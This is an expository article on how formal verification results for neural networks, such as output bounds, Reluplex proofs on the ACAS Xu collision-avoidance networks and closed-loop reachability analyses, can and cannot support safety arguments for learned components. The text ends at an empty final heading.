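# Formal verification results as evidence in safety arguments for learned components

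## What a proof about a neural network states and what a safety argument claims

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated condition on every input in a stated set, including inputs that no tester tried. Aviation has used it for years. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) reports that engineers use an analyser called Astrée to show that aircraft software of up to a few million lines of C contains no run-time errors such as arithmetic overflow.

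Neural networks are a harder case because training sets their behaviour from data, so a reviewer has no written specification of each step to read. Good scores on test data give only a statistical assurance tied to those data. Researchers have built verifiers, programs that try to prove a property of a trained network and return "proved", "violated" or "unknown". Developers and regulators would like to use these results as evidence that an aircraft or a vehicle containing a learned component (a part whose behaviour comes from training) is acceptably safe. But a proof covers only the function the network computes from numbers to numbers, so it does not by itself show that the machine is safe for the people around it.

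### Hazards, claims and evidence

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as two aircraft flying too close together or a vehicle moving too fast to stop before hitting a person in its path. A network's output becomes part of a hazard only when brakes, rudders or pilots act on it.

A safety argument, or safety case, is a structured set of claims, reasoning and evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body, maintains. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) includes separate symbols for claims (which it calls "goals"), strategies that explain how lower claims support a higher one, items of evidence, context that limits where a claim applies, and assumptions, which are statements the author deliberately leaves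 without support.

Take an invented example, a driverless cart that carries boxes along a warehouse aisle. A small neural network sets its speed. Part of the argument might run:

- Claim: the cart is acceptably safe around staff in this aisle. Context: the aisle is level, and staff mostly walk down the middle.
- Strategy: deal with each hazard in turn. Assumption: the hazard analysis found every credible hazard.
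- Claim, for one hazard: the cart never moves too fast to stop before a person in its path.
- Two claims that support it: the network never outputs a speed above 1.5 metres per second, and from that speed the brakes stop the cart within the reach of its forward scanner.
- Evidence: a verifier's result for the network, and brake tests for the cart.

The proof is at the bottom of one branch of the safety argument. Everything above it is reasoning that a reader may reject, and SCSC warns that drawing an argument in the notation does not establish that it is true.

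Arguing this way about neural networks goes back at least to 2003, when Kurd and Kelly wrote in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* that networks had only advisory roles in safety-critical work because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for them. They proposed four criteria: the network should compute the intended function or a safe part of it, behave predictably and repeatably while it learns, tolerate faults in its inputs, and not create hazardous outputs. For the last of these they suggested output monitors or bounds. Urban and Miné judge that most verification methods for networks aim at the two criteria on inputs and outputs. Kurd and Kelly count any input outside the specified set as a fault, and they wanted safe outputs whatever the state of the input. Verifiers only partly address this, because they prove properties of the network's behaviour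 on inputs inside a specified set.

### What a ReLU network computes

A network passes its input through a series of layers. In the notation of *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), layer i multiplies the previous layer's values z(i−1) by a matrix W(i) of weights learned in training and adds a vector b(i). It then applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

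A ReLU unit is either off (output zero) or on (output equal to input). If we fix which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, so a ReLU network is made up of linear pieces. Verifiers rely heavily on this structure.

The cart's network has one input and two units:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x) + 1

Here x is the cart's position across the aisle, from 0 at the left wall to 1 at the right, and y is its speed in metres per second. The network sets the speed to 1 m/s at either wall and lowers it to 0.5 m/s in the middle, where people walk. A real network would have at least thousands of units, and its weights wouldn't be round numbers.

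### Three kinds of property

Most properties of a network on its own have the same form, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang write as a precondition and a postcondition. The property holds if every input that satisfies the precondition produces an output that satisfies the postcondition. Two of the three kinds of property that matter for safety arguments are special cases of this form.

Local robustness concerns one given input. Suppose a classifier f scores each possible label, and x₀ is an input whose correct label is c. The network is locally robust at x₀ if c has the highest score for every x within a distance ε of x₀. If the network outputs a quantity instead of a label, the condition becomes |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ for a stated δ. For example, the cart's network outputs a speed of 0.8 at x₀ = 0.8, and that speed changes by at most 0.1 for any x within 0.1 of x₀.

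The choice of distance affects which changes a proof covers. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard-camera picture of a red traffic light in which turning a single pixel green makes a network report a green light. Many proofs measure distance by the largest change in any one input, so they allow every pixel to vary a little. Such a proof with a small ε would probably not cover this case, because the one pixel changes a lot.

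An output-range bound means that l ≤ f(x) ≤ u for every input x in a region X. For example, "the speed is at most 1.5 for every x from 0 to 1" bounds the output over the whole interval without referring to any particular test case.

Closed-loop reachability brings in the rest of the machine. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, distinguish open-loop verification, which concerns the network's output set, from the closed-loop kind, in which the network controls a dynamic system over some period, for instance a car that must keep a safe distance. The closed-loop proof needs a plant model, meaning equations for how the physical system moves. Write s(t) for the state at step t, h for a model of the sensors, w(t) for disturbances such as wind, and g for the plant:

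s(t+1) = g(s(t), f(h(s(t))), w(t))

The verifier starts from a set R(0) that contains every permitted starting state. It then computes from each R(t) a set R(t+1) that contains every state the equation can produce from R(t) under any permitted disturbance. If none of the sets R(0) to R(T) contains an unsafe state, the modelled system is safe for T steps. If every step from a state in some set R leads to a state in R, and R contains nothing unsafe, the guarantee has no time limit.

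Suppose the cart starts 4 metres from a closed gate, and in the plant model the distance shrinks by 0.1·y metres every tenth of a second. If y is known to be at most 1.5, the cart must be at least 2.5 metres from the gate after one second. In fact y never exceeds 1, so in the model the cart would be at least 3 metres away. The loose bound on the network makes the bound on the distance loose too, and the error grows with every step.

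### One bound worked by hand

The simplest way to try to prove that y is at most 1.5 is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the calculation with a range. For x between 0 and 1, 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so the first unit's output lies in [0, 1]. The second unit's output also lies in [0, 1]. The method therefore bounds y between 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 and 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, which is too loose to prove that y is at most 1.5.

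The true range is [0.5, 1]. The method got 2 by taking x = 1 in the first unit and x = 0 in the second, which no single input can do. Since 2 is above 1.5 the verifier cannot conclude that the property holds, and it has no input that breaks it either, so the answer is "unknown". Cutting the input range at 0.5 and repeating the calculation on each half settles the matter:

| Range of x | ReLU(2x − 1) | ReLU(x) | y by intervals | True range of y |
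|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0.5, 1] |
| [0, 0.5] | 0 | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
| [0.5, 1] | [0, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [0.5, 1] |

The upper bound is at most 1.5 on each half, and the two halves cover every x, so the answer is now "proved". The network has not changed, so the earlier "unknown" was due to the method's limited precision.

Interval arithmetic is sound, meaning that it never proves a false property, because the range it computes always contains the true range. A tester, by contrast, could try x = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, see speeds of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75, and wrongly conclude that y never exceeds 0.8, when it does at both walls.

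Interval arithmetic is not complete, however, because a complete verifier can prove every true property if it has enough time. For example, y is at most 1, but interval arithmetic cannot prove this however finely one cuts the input range. The last piece runs from 1 − w to 1 for some width w, and the interval bound on it is 1 + w, which gets closer to 1 as w shrinks but never reaches it. Splitting into cases by whether each unit is on or off does prove the property. Below 0.5 the first unit is off and y = 1 − x; above 0.5 both units are on and y = x. Both formulas are linear, so each has its largest value at an end of its range, and that value is 1.

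Complete verifiers for ReLU networks automate this second kind of reasoning. In a common design described by Urban and Miné, the verifier writes the input range, the layers and the *opposite* of the desired property as constraints, then searches for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. For "y is at most 0.9", the verifier would find x = 1 and report a violation. Run time grows with the number of on-off combinations, which can double with every unit. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids very long run times in the worst case.

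A more precise analysis can also make splitting unnecessary. In a lecture example from *Static Analysis for Machine Learning* (Urban, 2024), interval arithmetic puts the two outputs of a small network in [0, 10] and [−4, 4]. These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether one output is always larger. Expressing each unit as a formula in the original inputs narrows the ranges to [2, 8] and [−1, 1], which proves that the first output is always larger.

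### Six premises between the proof and the hazard

Suppose, then, that a verifier has answered "proved" for the cart's limit of 1.5 m/s. For that answer to support the claim about the hazard, six further statements have to hold:

1. The verifier is sound.
2. The deployed network behaves as the verified one does.
3. The verified inputs cover the operating domain, the conditions for which the argument claims safety.
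4. The verified property implies the component's safety requirement.
5. Any plant or sensor model in the proof covers reality.
6. The safety requirement controls the hazard.

If a premise is false, the proof no longer supports the safety claim about the cart, but the claim may still be true and other evidence may support it. An author can include each premise in the safety argument as a claim with its own evidence or as an assumption, and a theorem prover can then check how the pieces fit together. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out AMLAS, a method for writing safety cases for machine learning that already has a place for most of these premises. Its template for formal verification includes a claim that the formal model adequately represents the network and its environment, and a justification that the proved properties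 capture the intent of the safety requirement. It has no separate claim that the verifier is sound, which is instead implicit in the claim that the results prove the properties.

A verifier's soundness is awkward to check because a bare "proved" comes with nothing to run, whereas anyone can run the network on a counterexample and see whether it fails. The rules of the 2025 competition reflect this difference. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and nothing for "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong one. When tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to produce the input. Urban and Miné point out that even a method with a soundness theorem can have mistakes in its pen-and-paper proof or bugs in its code.

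The deployed network can differ from the verified one because engineers compress it for a smaller chip, or because the chip rounds where the proof assumed exact real numbers. Paterson and colleagues describe a vehicle whose on-board software library stores the weights at lower resolution than the library used in development, and they recommend rerunning the verification activities on the target hardware. The cart example leaves a margin for rounding error, since the true maximum is 1 and the limit is 1.5. If the developer had relied on the tight bound of 1, even the smallest upward rounding error could have exceeded it.

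The weakest point of the cart's proof as safety evidence is its coverage of the operating domain. The verifier assumed that the position reading x lies between 0 and 1. If the aisle opens into a loading bay and x climbs to 1.6, the network outputs 1.6 m/s, which is above the limit, even though the proof is still correct. Local robustness leaves a different gap, since each proof covers only a small neighbourhood of one example. Paterson and colleagues describe a check that a road-sign detector withstands simulated fog up to a certain density on every image in a verification set. The proof does not cover other images in the same fog. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, argue that what matters is robustness across the inputs the component will meet in operation, and that hardly any network is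 robust to every perturbation of every input.

Whether the property implies the requirement depends on the requirement's wording. "Never output more than 1.5 m/s" follows directly from the bound. "Output at most 0.6 m/s in the middle fifth of the aisle" does not, although the network satisfies it. For perception, the argument from property to requirement is usually much longer. One requirement in the road-sign example is that the detector find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres of the vehicle. This is a rate over real frames, and yes-or-no robustness results at chosen images, however many there are, do not imply it without a further statistical argument.

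A plain output bound uses no model, so it does not need the premise about models. A closed-loop proof depends heavily on that premise, because the cart's distance to the gate follows the equation only if the wheels do not slip and the floor does not slope. The fog check depends on it too, because the proof is about a formula for how fog changes pixels, and real fog may change them differently.

The requirement itself may be inadequate. Suppose the cart brakes at 1 m/s² on a dry floor and its scanner has a range of 2 metres. From 1.5 m/s, it stops in about 1.1 metres, well inside that range. On a wet floor with half the braking, it needs 2.25 metres and can hit someone even though the network does exactly what the verifier proved. The requirements may also fail to cover every hazard. AMLAS records as an assumption that the system's safety process has identified the right requirements, but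 Paterson and colleagues report a case in which it had not. When AMLAS was applied to a decision-support tool for prostate cancer diagnosis, deployment exposed hazardous conditions that the design stage had missed, including a correct diagnosis accompanied by an incomplete map of the affected tissue. The discovery led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis.

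## Ten properties of a collision-avoidance network, checked one decision at a time

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have probably tested their verifiers on its neural networks more often than on any other safety-critical networks. Once a second, the system compares the aircraft it protects (the ownship) with a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary. The other four advise a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

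Each advisory depends on seven inputs: the distance between the aircraft, the intruder's bearing from the ownship's nose, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new states with given probabilities, instead of writing rules for choosing among the five advisories. They then computed a score for every advisory at every point of a grid over the seven inputs.

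The resulting lookup table has 120 million grid points and 600 million scores, which fill more than 2 gigabytes even after the designers reduced the original by a factor of 180 (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). Older avionics computers cannot hold that much, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore trained networks to reproduce the scores. One large network took only 2.4 megabytes but needed fifty times as long as the table to produce an advisory. They replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation.

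In 10 million simulated encounters, the final set of networks had a slightly lower probability of a near mid-air collision than the table (1.45 versus 1.47 in 10,000). Julian and colleagues note that even millions of simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and suggest formal verification as a way to do so.

### How Reluplex decides a property

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) had already tried this in *Reluplex* on an early prototype of the 45 networks. Each prototype network has five inputs, because the previous advisory and the vertical time only select which network runs. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total. It has five outputs, one score per advisory, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. The 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, too many for a verifier to check one by one.

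Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property. It represents each ReLU unit by two variables, the sum going in and the value coming out. The rest of the network is a set of linear equations, which the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, can handle. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and, when one falls outside its permitted range, adjusts others to bring it back. Reluplex also temporarily allows trial values that violate "out = max(0, in)" and repairs them as it goes.

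The warehouse cart's network, y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x) + 1, shows the procedure in simplified form. To prove that the speed stays below 1.5 m/s, Reluplex looks for an x between 0 and 1 with y at least 1.5:

1. Start at x = 0. A speed of 1.5 then needs an output of 0.5 from the first unit, but that unit's input is −1, so its output should be 0.
2. Repair the unit by raising its input to 0.5, which moves x to 0.75. The second unit now outputs 0.75, and the speed drops to 0.75.
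3. Getting back to 1.5 needs an output of 1.25 from the first unit, and so x = 1.125, which is outside the range.
4. When repairs to one unit reach a set number (five in the experiments), split on it. The two cases are the linear formulas already worked out for the cart, and neither exceeds 1, so no such input exists and the property holds.

The second unit never needed a split, because its input cannot be negative. Reluplex uses this kind of reasoning heavily. Each split narrows the ranges of other variables, and the narrower ranges often settle which other units are on. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled the rest.

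The algorithm is sound and complete in theory, but the program uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. It measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error is too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. A safety argument that cited their proofs would need other evidence that the verifier is sound.

### What held and what did not

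Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Each has an input region and a condition on the scores, and some apply to only one network.

| Property | Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for clear of conflict at most 1,500 | 45 | proved on 41, timeout on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict not the worst score | 36 | proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
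| 3 | Intruder close ahead, head-on: not clear of conflict | 42 | proved on all | 8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, slower, same direction: not clear of conflict | 42 | proved on all | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| 6 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | not given |
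| 8 | Large vertical separation, previously weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| 9 | Intruder near, previously weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

The ten properties make 171 pairs of property and network. Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and left 5 undecided. Katz and colleagues also proved local robustness at a few arbitrary points of one network. At one of these points, the proof took six seconds for a distance of 0.01 and four hours for a distance of 0.1, so the time a proof takes can rise steeply with the size of its region.

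### Property 3: an intruder head-on

Property 3 looks closest to the hazard. Its input region is:

- distance from 1,500 to 1,800 feet;
- bearing within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite;
- ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second, and intruder speed of at least 960.

The property requires that clear of conflict not have the lowest score for any input in which a fast intruder is coming straight at the ownship from close range. In a safety argument, the proof would support a claim that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" in that situation.

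The region covers about one forty-millionth of a network's input range by volume. In the networks' inputs, relative heading runs from −π to π, so an intruder one degree to the other side of exactly opposite has a heading of about −3.12 and is not covered by the proof.

A bigger problem is how late property 3 applies. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) defines a near mid-air collision as a horizontal separation below 500 feet with no vertical separation left. Aircraft in the region of property 3 approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 22 feet in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass well within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises. An advisory that could prevent this would have had to come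 several seconds earlier, at distances the property does not cover. Property 4 is more useful because the ownship is overtaking a slower intruder and has between 2 and 6.5 seconds before the gap shrinks to 500 feet.

The proof also concerns the scores for one exact input at a time, but the system combines scores from several. Julian and colleagues describe how ACAS Xu allows for imperfect sensors by taking several possible states, weighting them by likelihood, and picking the advisory with the best combined score. Suppose, with invented numbers where lower is better, that one state puts the intruder slightly to the left and gives strong right a score of 0, clear of conflict 1 and every other turn 10. A second, equally likely state puts it slightly to the right and gives strong left 0, clear of conflict 1 and every other turn 10. Both states satisfy property 3, because clear of conflict is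 not the best choice in either. But clear of conflict averages 1 and no turn averages better than 5, so the system advises no turn. A property that names the winning advisory, such as property 5, avoids this problem if every possible state lies in its region.

### Property 2: a violation that turned out to be acceptable

Property 2 covers cases where the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 kilometres) and flying at 60 feet per second or less, while the ownship is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. It applies to any bearing and heading. The property requires that clear of conflict not have the highest score, which would make it the worst of the five choices. Katz and colleagues checked the 36 networks for which the previous advisory was a turn, and 35 violated the property.

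They later decided this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The bias probably comes in part from the table. Julian and colleagues describe a penalty on the clear-of-conflict advisory that applies when a turn is already under way and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if both flew straight. The penalty is meant to stop the system from ending a turn too early.

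Property 2 is evidence about unnecessary turns more than about collisions, and it is weak evidence, since a network could satisfy it by ranking clear of conflict fourth out of five and still order a turn. How Katz and colleagues responded to the violations matters more for a safety argument. They expected the property to hold, found it false on 35 networks and concluded that their expectation was wrong. This is normal in research, but a safety requirement needs a source outside the judgement of the people checking it. If property 2 had no such source, an assessor would have to ask where the other nine properties came from.

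### Property 8: a real disagreement with the table

Property 8 applies only to the network for a previous advisory of weak left and 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation. The intruder is up to 60,760 feet away, behind the ownship and to its right (a bearing between −π and −0.75π), and its heading is within 0.1 radians of the ownship's. Both aircraft fly at 600 to 1,200 feet per second. Either clear of conflict or weak left must have the lowest score.

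Reluplex found an input for which the network violates the property. The network disagreed with the lookup table on that input, which confirmed a discrepancy that Katz and colleagues had also seen in simulations. They planned to retrain the network.

A proof of the property would have supported a claim about unnecessary turns when the aircraft are far apart in altitude, for one of the 45 networks. The violation was arguably more useful to the developers because it gave them a specific fault to fix.

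### How much the ten proofs can support

Katz and colleagues group their properties under three aims: no unnecessary turns, uniform advisories within each region, and no strong turns when loss of vertical separation is far off. They do not trace any property to a hazard analysis or a standard. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, object that the ten properties have no explicit link to the collision-avoidance standard, and they believe that proving them is not enough for certification. They use the lookup table as the requirement instead.

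The objection is correct, but the ten properties were probably never meant to meet it. *Reluplex* mainly presents an algorithm, and evaluating it required realistic questions with definite answers on a network larger than earlier verifiers could handle. Julian and Kochenderfer, who had helped develop the networks, co-wrote the paper, so the questions were informed. Katz and colleagues also named the missing step, which was to verify that following the advisories actually avoids collisions. But they called proofs that no erroneous alert can occur "paramount" for certifying the system, and a reader could easily overestimate how much of that proof the ten results provide.

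Run time is probably a smaller obstacle to proving more properties than it was in 2017, when Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each of the 41 networks on which it proved property 1. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report a benchmark that extends the first four properties to all 45 networks and keeps the other six on one network each, for 186 instances in total. Each tool had 116 seconds per instance. Another benchmark in the competition rewrites the networks in ACAS Xu instances into equivalent ones that are harder to verify, because its proposers think many established instances are now too easy or too hard to tell verifiers apart. A verifier that settles ACAS Xu instances within 116 seconds each would need at most about 32 hours for a thousand of them, so a developer could check far more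 of the input range than the ten properties cover.

More properties of the same form would still describe one decision at a time. A network that advised a strong left turn one second and a strong right turn the next would satisfy properties 3 and 4 at every step, while the ownship flew almost straight towards the intruder. Bak and Tran point out that proving safety takes a closed-loop analysis, because the system can change its advice later. When they analysed whole encounters, they found collisions. In a safety argument, a single-decision proof can support a claim as narrow as the property, such as "the network does not advise clear of conflict in this region". The claim that the aircraft stay apart needs evidence about the whole encounter.

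## The same collision avoidance checked over whole encounters

A proof that two aircraft stay apart has to cover the encounter from when the intruder comes into range until the danger has passed, because each advisory changes the positions that the next one depends on.

A verifier can work through this loop forward or backward, as *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) describes for any system that a neural network controls. Forward reachability starts from the possible initial states and computes where the system can go. Backward reachability starts from the dangerous states and computes which earlier states lead into them.

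### Forward from the first detection

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, took the forward approach. Some of the ACAS X systems were not public, so they built two simplified versions. HorizontalCAS resembles early versions of ACAS Xu and gives the same five turn advisories. VerticalCAS resembles the version for large manned aircraft and gives nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". For VerticalCAS, a near mid-air collision means that the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

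They divided the possible encounter states into small boxes, called cells, and then proceeded as follows:

1. Mark every cell in which an encounter can begin.
2. For each marked cell, use a verifier called ReluVal to find every advisory the network might give somewhere in that cell.
3. For each of those advisories, use the equations of motion to bound where the aircraft can be one second later. The cells that this region touches form the next marked set.
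4. Repeat until the marked set contains a collision cell or stops changing.

If the set stops changing and contains no collision cell, the guarantee has no time limit.

In one VerticalCAS cell, with boundaries invented for this example, a level intruder is 100 to 120 feet above the ownship, which is climbing at 0 to 1 foot per second. If ReluVal shows that the network can only advise a descent there, which the model treats as a downward acceleration of 12.2 feet per second squared, the gap one second later is between 105.1 and 126.1 feet. If ReluVal cannot rule out a climb, the method must also add the range from 92.9 to 113.9 feet for the whole cell, even if the network advises climbing only in one corner of it. The method then marks every cell that these ranges touch, which enlarges the set again.

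All these errors can only make the set of states too large. A proof therefore holds for the network itself at every point in the cells, as long as the aircraft move as the model allows. A failed proof does not establish that a collision can happen, because the collision may be possible only for the enlarged set.

Both stand-ins passed under the strictest version of the motion model. In it, every advisory produces one exact response, except that "clear of conflict" in VerticalCAS still allows the ownship to accelerate up or down by as much as 3 feet per second squared:

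| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 9, with 125 ReLU units each | 40, with 125 ReLU units each |
| Intruder in the proof | flies level | flies straight |
| Aircraft speeds | horizontal speeds are not inputs | 200 ft/s (ownship), 185 ft/s (intruder) |
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Verifier queries | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time for the queries | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |
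| Smallest separation proved | 390 feet, vertical | 1,046 feet, horizontal |

Julian and Kochenderfer then loosened the assumptions to see when the proofs would fail. The VerticalCAS proof held when the pilot's acceleration could differ from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not by 6. It also failed with a three-second pilot delay, because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following the old advice. It held again after they added a rule blocking a second reversal.

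HorizontalCAS was more fragile. Even slightly inexact turn rates let the marked set reach a collision. Networks retrained with a lower penalty for alerts tolerated turn-rate errors of 0.2 degrees per second but alerted more often. With position errors of up to 5%, ReluVal took about a hundred times longer and the proof failed. In many cells the network might advise either a strong left or a strong right, so in the model it could keep switching between them until the aircraft collided. The proof also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed.

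These limits are much tighter than the ones the designers used. When they computed the HorizontalCAS score table, they let the intruder turn at up to 1 degree per second. They could accept some unlikely collisions in exchange for fewer alerts, but forward reachability counts any possible collision as a failure, however small its probability. The proof therefore covers a narrower range of behaviour than the system was designed for.

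### Forward analysis of the ACAS Xu networks

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) applied forward reachability to the ACAS Xu networks themselves, using the five that run when both aircraft are at the same altitude. They objected that Julian and Kochenderfer had checked for collisions only at whole seconds and so could have missed one between two checks.

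For HorizontalCAS, the margin happens to be large enough to cover the time between checks. The distance between the aircraft can change by at most 385 feet per second, and no moment is more than half a second from a check, so a separation of 1,046 feet at every check means at least about 850 feet in between. The objection would be serious without such a margin. Clavière and colleagues avoided the problem by computing boxes that enclose every position, including those between checks. They also allowed for computing time by having each advisory take effect one second after the measurements it is based on.

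Each encounter begins when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet of the ownship. The ownship flies at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. They divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 boxes and split any box they couldn't prove safe into eight smaller ones, at most twice. After about 12 days, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. That share fell to around 75% when the intruder approached from the front left or front right.

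The remaining 9.7% of starting boxes are unknown. The 90.3% is a share of boxes that all count equally, so it is not the probability that a real encounter ends safely, which depends on how often each kind of encounter occurs.

Clavière and colleagues suggest a monitor that switches to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a state the proof doesn't cover. In a safety argument, the proof could then support a claim about only the states it covers, and the monitor and second controller would need separate evidence. That evidence would also have to cover other speeds, since the proof is for a single pair of speeds.

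### Backward from the collision

Bak and Tran wanted to cover the whole range of speeds for which the networks were trained, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the ownship and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. Two changes made this feasible. They worked backward, so that the computer spends time only on states that can lead to a collision. They also quantized the state of the encounter, rounding it to the nearest point of a grid before passing it to the network. Quantization doesn't change the weights, but it changes the controller's behaviour, because every state in a grid cell now receives the same advisory.

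Rounding the inputs to a finite grid removes the need for a neural-network verifier, because a program can run the network on each grid point and read off the advisory. Backward methods for continuous outputs, such as that of Rober and colleagues, have to replace the network with upper and lower bounds over a whole region. Loose bounds make the set of dangerous states too large, and the excess carries over into every earlier step.

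The search goes back one second at a time:

1. Divide all collision states into small pieces by position, heading and the two speeds. For each piece, consider all five advisories that could have led to it, with the aircraft either staying at the same altitude or converging vertically.
2. Reverse the equations of motion for one second under that advisory. This gives the exact set of states from which the aircraft would have arrived in the piece.
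3. Run the networks on every grid cell that this earlier set touches, and keep only the cells where a network really gives that advisory.
4. If a kept cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, there is a path from a legitimate start to a collision. Otherwise repeat from the kept cells.
5. If no cells remain on any branch, no encounter ends in that piece.

For example, suppose both aircraft are flying east at the moment of collision, the intruder at 1,100 feet per second and the ownship at 100, with the ownship 200 feet to the north. If the last advisory was clear of conflict, then one second earlier the intruder was 1,000 feet further west relative to the ownship. The program runs all five networks, one for each possible previous advisory, on that earlier position. If none of them gives clear of conflict, the aircraft cannot have collided in this way. If any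 does, the program searches another second back.

Bak and Tran prove that the search is sound for the quantized system. They also prove that, as the grid gets finer, the search eventually either proves a quantized system safe or finds a collision in the original system. To find such a collision, they replay each dangerous start on the original networks without rounding.

Their model of the encounter is favourable to the system:

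- The sensors have no error.
- The ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately.
- The ownship keeps a constant speed and makes ideal turns.
- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.

The checks over whole encounters assume accurate sensors, pilots who respond promptly and intruders that do not turn, and they test for collisions only once a second. These assumptions weaken any proof of safety, since real pilots are slow and real intruders turn. However, they make a collision more convincing as evidence, because noisy sensors or a manoeuvring intruder cannot have caused it. If the collision can be replayed, it also does not depend on the soundness of the search that found it.

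### Collisions in the original networks

The first attempt covered the full speed range with a coarse grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 pieces to check. The search usually found a dangerous start in less than a minute, and replays on the original networks ended in collisions too. Bak and Tran describe four of the collisions they found in detail:

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Length | What happened |
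|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 58 s | The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft still collided |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 61 s | The advisories turned the ownship back into the intruder's path |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 75 s | The system kept advising a right turn through the last few seconds |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 159 s | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

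In the 61-second encounter, the intruder started about 61,500 feet away, behind the ownship, and flew nearly ten times as fast. Judging by the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran give, the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if both had continued straight. The system advised "clear of conflict" for seven seconds, then a weak right turn for 47 seconds, and the aircraft ended up 254 feet apart. This is the most serious of the four for a safety argument, because the learned component caused the collision it was there to prevent.

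The fault in the slow-intruder case seems to lie in how the network receives the intruder's bearing, as a number between −π and π. Both ends of that range represent the same direction, straight behind the ownship. The advisory switched when the bearing jumped from one end to the other, and Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. A developer could fix such a fault by representing the angle differently and retraining. The 58-second collision looks more like a limit of the design, and Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range beyond 60,760 feet or adding a "do not turn" advisory.

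The designers trained the networks for a range of speeds that includes a drone flying at 68 knots and an aircraft flying at 650. Such encounters may be rare, but anyone who relied on that rarity in a safety argument would have to state the assumption and support it with evidence from real traffic. The speeds in the slow-intruder case, about 66 and 231 knots, are a much less unusual combination.

The replays refute the claim that these networks always prevent collisions when everything else goes well. They do not show whether the original lookup table would have done better in the same encounters. They also involve an early prototype, so they are not evidence that later versions of ACAS Xu have the same faults.

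### What random simulation missed

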